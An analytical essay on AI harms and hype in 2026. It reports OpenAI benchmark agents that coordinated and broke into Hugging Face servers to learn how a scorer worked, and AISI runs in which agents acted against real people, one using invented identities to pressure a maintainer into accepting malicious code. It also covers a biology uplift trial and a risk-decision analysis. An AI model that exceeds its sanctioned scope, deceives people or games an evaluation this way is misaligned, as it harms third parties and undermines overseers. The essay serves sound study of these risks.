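In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

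Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's designers hadn't realised that some of the weaknesses they chose couldn't be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the attack.

The agents soon worked out the answers they had to submit, but assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

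The agents were therefore very good at breaking in but wrong about whether it would help them. They used that skill to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Weaker agents that made the same mistake about the scorer would probably have stayed stuck on their tasks.

METR found that the agents, working as a group, reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent did much of the organising. Records from a random sample of 30 agents show that nine had received assignments from it, directly or through others. The group was also clumsy, and some agents kept getting in others' way after being asked to pause. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would measure neither the added ability nor the confusion.

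Access and safeguards mattered as well. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and the agents shared an internal service that they could misuse to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet use in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to a related problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those signs were. An alarm led the company to investigate only on 19 July, about a week after the main attack.

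METR's account is limited and its counts are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could investigate. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

The attack also revived the argument about advertising. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, but Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Both could be right, since a company can seek publicity from a real break-in. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so OpenAI can't have invented the attack to make its models look powerful.

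### AISI's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In ten runs, agents went outside the challenge and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

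In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these cases, though it says that only human vigilance prevented harm in several of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
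|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The results would fit a danger that grows with capability if the five other models were weaker, but differences in training could also explain why one model took more of these actions than another. The runs also weren't independent, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused what it had left online. The table is therefore poor evidence of how often any of these models would misbehave elsewhere.

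AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents sometimes went outside the challenge even when the instructions were correct. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as part of the test, though this would have made no difference to someone deciding whether to run the code.

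AISI says it had accepted open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In 2021, Bowman worried that understating models' abilities would leave people unprepared. AISI is unlikely to have been misled by critics of hype, since its job is to test these abilities, but it still acted on an outdated estimate of them.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

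In the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, agents did more than their supervisors expected. In biology, however, the best experiment so far found that novices got less from the models than experts had predicted. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

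The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people in either group succeeded that this difference is no evidence that the models made things worse. The result is consistent with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight, but it agrees with the data on partial progress. The LLM group had a higher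 completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

Before the results were known, a separate survey asked specialists and experienced forecasters to predict them. They expected 12% of people to succeed without LLMs and 27% with them. They overestimated how many novices would succeed and expected a much larger benefit from the models than the trial found. A confident claim that mid-2025 models would more than double a novice's chances would therefore have been poorly supported. Several developers warned more cautiously in 2025 that they couldn't rule out meaningful help, and that warning is still reasonable because the trial couldn't rule it out either.

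Good scores on biology benchmarks seem to have been a poor guide to how useful the models would be to a novice. Experts write the benchmark questions in terms a novice may not know. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice may not be able to spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. The need for practical skill is an unintended safeguard here.

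Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, and the researchers simplified some of the work. But attackers might also have more time, more experience and better models.

Anthropic's later statements sound more alarming mainly because its models have improved. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company says that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 weren't capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models are. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the company's assessment of that generation roughly matches the trial's results.

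By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. By contrast, it said a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, could give "limited" help to people who lack the ability to make such weapons, again with some uncertainty.

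These are a company's judgements about its own products, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of what Anthropic has published, notes that the judgement about new weapons depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. It adds that, as far as its authors know, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for that threshold in May. A new trial with current models would give much better evidence of whether they now help novices more.

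Even that wouldn't settle how much risk comes from people who already have laboratory skills. Anthropic reported in September that it had banned users, all working scientists, in five cases where their work could have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying it can't "assert that they intended harm". It presents the cases as evidence of what the models can do, but not as evidence that anyone would use them to make a weapon. The trial is weak evidence about what a model might add to the work of such scientists, because people who can already do the practical work don't face the obstacle that stopped most of the novices.

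### When people trust a system too much

Hong and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of LLMs. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups found the work about equally frustrating, so the users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

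Experience seems to have corrected an exaggerated belief, but in a setting where mistakes were hard to miss, because participants could see when the cells died or a sample failed its test. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not learn for years that the answer was wrong, and may trust the chatbot more in the meantime because nothing bad has happened.

Excessive trust is a standard concern in the academic literature. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 179 documents and found 378 distinct ethical issues. He connects excessive trust with the tendency to treat chatbots as if they were human. Thais argues more broadly that people who overestimate a technology are more likely to expose the public to a dangerous version of it and to adopt misguided policies.

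Careless checking can outweigh an improvement in accuracy, as with the agency whose staff stopped catching a tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, each wrong answer does the same harm, and anyone who checks an answer notices if it is wrong.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Share checked | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, careful users | 50 | 80% | 10 |
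| The same tool after people have praised it | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| A better tool with a 2% error rate | 20 | 10% | 18 |

To match the careful users' ten, people with the better tool would have to go on checking at least half of its answers.

The harm from misplaced trust is limited, though, by how often the tool is wrong. If the error rate fell below 1%, fewer than ten wrong answers in 1,000 would get through even if nobody checked anything. This harm therefore depends on capability too, but a large enough improvement reduces it however careless users are, whereas greater capability increases the harm hackers can do.

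Checking less isn't always a mistake either. If a check costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $30, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above about 3.3%. People who stop checking the better tool are right to do so, because its error rate is 2%. People who stop checking the first tool because it was advertised as having a 2% error rate save $600 on 600 checks but lose $900 through 30 more errors, so the hype costs them $300.

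This calculation assumes that whoever does the checking also bears the harm from errors. An agency that decides benefit claims saves staff time by checking less, while the claimants suffer from its mistakes. It might therefore rationally check too little even if it knew the exact error rate. Correcting the hype would then do less good than making the agency liable for its errors.

People may also stop checking because they have too much to review, even if they know the tool makes mistakes. At the company that tried to double its output of code, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes at least partly because there were so many more of them.

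Underestimating a system can be just as harmful as overestimating it when the danger comes from what the system does well. Someone who overestimates a tool's accuracy will check it too little, while someone who underestimates an agent's skill may give it too much access, as AISI did. Companies that overstate what AI can do and critics who understate it can therefore both make it more dangerous.

### Harms that need little skill from the machine

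Generative AI systems have been capable of causing some harms for years. Hagendorff lists deepfakes, cloned voices, fake identities, text that expresses racist or sexist stereotypes, and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. He searched for papers from 2021 onwards, so researchers were already discussing these harms when the best models were far weaker than today's.

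A phishing message can make money even if it fools very few of the people who receive it. If one recipient in 10,000 sends $2,000, a million messages bring in $200,000. A better model might fool twice as many people, but the criminal doesn't need one. Evidence that the model can't reason properly wouldn't protect the victims, though a bank might by delaying unusual payments.

Anthropic's report on misuse broadly fits this pattern. It covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and propaganda. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the people responsible used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one campaign, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, used the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. But those models were newer and had stricter safeguards, and the later Opus models are also quite capable. The report shows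 only that people can do these things without the most powerful systems.

The harm from surveillance depends partly on how capable the system is. A crude tool may be enough to frighten people, but CBS News reports that some of the users had Claude do work that would otherwise have needed a team of engineers. A government that can't hire those engineers gains more from a better model.

Marcus adds discrimination in hiring, insurance and housing to the list, as well as software that denies insurance claims. These harms come mostly from the authority an organisation gives the software. Greater accuracy might reduce them if the organisation wants accurate decisions, but an organisation that mainly wants an excuse to refuse people has no reason to buy a better tool.

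| Harm | What if the system were much weaker? | What the harm mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking into another company | Most attacks would fail | Capability |
| Help with making a biological weapon | The user would get little from it | Capability |
| Lasting loss of human control | People could stop the system | Capability |
| Wrong answers that nobody checks | More harm, if people trusted it as much | The gap between belief and fact |
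| An agent with more access than its supervisors can safely manage | Less harm, because it could do less with the access | Capability and the gap |
| Lower wages because of a threat to replace staff | The threat might still work as a bluff | The gap, or capability if the software can do the job |
| Phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes | Nearly as much harm, if the results were still convincing | Little capability |
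| Discrimination by an organisation that doesn't care about accuracy | About as much harm | Little capability, but a lot of authority |

A harm can move from one category to another. Voice-cloning fraud once depended on capability, because early imitations fooled nobody. After the imitations became convincing, further improvements mattered less than the price of a cloned voice and whether banks still accepted a voice as proof of identity. Ordinary models may similarly begin to give hackers some of the help that only the best models give now. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack.

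### Acting before anyone knows who is right

The most severe harms depend on how capable AI is, so evidence that companies exaggerate what it can do should make those harms seem less likely. But that evidence doesn't necessarily change what a government should do about them. Sætra and Danaher point out that organisations routinely plan for unlikely disasters while dealing with everyday problems. Their example is a chemical company that has to prevent spills now and also prepare for the possible failure of its whole business model.

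Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that companies are overstating AI's capabilities. It puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01 if they are and 0.10 if they aren't. These numbers are invented. The overall probability is then

P(catastrophe) = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037

The answer to one question is evidence about the other, because learning that the capabilities were overstated would lower the probability from 3.7% to 1%, and learning that they weren't would raise it to 10%. But suppose the government should act whenever the probability is above 0.5%. Both 1% and 10% are above that threshold, so the government should act whether or not the capabilities were overstated, and the two questions are practically independent for this decision.

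The threshold depends on what the government is thinking of doing. If a catastrophe would cost L, and a measure costing K would remove a fraction r of the risk, then the measure is worth its cost when

P(catastrophe) > K / (r × L)

Let L be $10 trillion and r be 10%. A measure that costs $5 billion, perhaps a system for monitoring and reporting incidents, has a threshold of 0.005. One that costs $30 billion, perhaps a long halt to training, has a threshold of 0.03.

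For the $30 billion measure, the dispute about hype matters. If capabilities are overstated, the government would spend $30 billion to prevent an expected loss of $10 billion. If they aren't, it would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion. Without further evidence it should go ahead, since 3.7% is above 3%. But it would do better to find out first, if it could do so quickly. There is a 70% chance that the answer would save it from wasting $20 billion, so knowing the answer would be worth up to $14 billion. For the $5 billion measure, knowing the answer would be worth nothing, because the government would go ahead either way.

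Practical independence also fails if overstated systems pose no catastrophic risk. Changing the 0.01 to zero makes the overall probability 0.03. The government should still take the $5 billion measure today, because the capabilities might not be overstated, but it should stop if it learns that they are.

Marcus's argument for preparing on a 5% chance that he is wrong can be read as this kind of hedge. With the invented numbers, somebody who is 95% sure that capabilities are overstated, and sees no catastrophic risk if they are, would put the overall probability of catastrophe at 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. That equals the threshold for the cheaper measure and is well below the threshold for the more expensive one. Marcus has a stronger case if he adds that unreliable systems could also cause a catastrophe, for example by escalating a war, because there would then be reason to prepare even if he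 were right about LLMs.

Asking only whether to act also leaves out how much to do. Sætra and Danaher recommend responding to a risk in proportion to its size, and list four standard options: tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A 1% risk and a 10% risk may both justify doing something, but the larger one could justify stopping work when the smaller one wouldn't.

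The probability of catastrophe is the weakest part of any such calculation. Sætra and Danaher accept that existential risks are extremely difficult to evaluate, and warn that exaggerating them could lead people to spend more on prevention than the risk justifies. If the probability is 0.0001 rather than 0.01, even the $5 billion measure isn't worthwhile when capabilities are overstated.

In biology, only some decisions depend on how capable the models are. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may be cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the models don't help novices much, since people could misuse synthetic DNA without AI. Blocking biology questions is harder to justify because it also stops legitimate research. To decide how much to block, Anthropic needs to know how much its current models would help someone make a weapon, which a trial with 2025 models can't measure.
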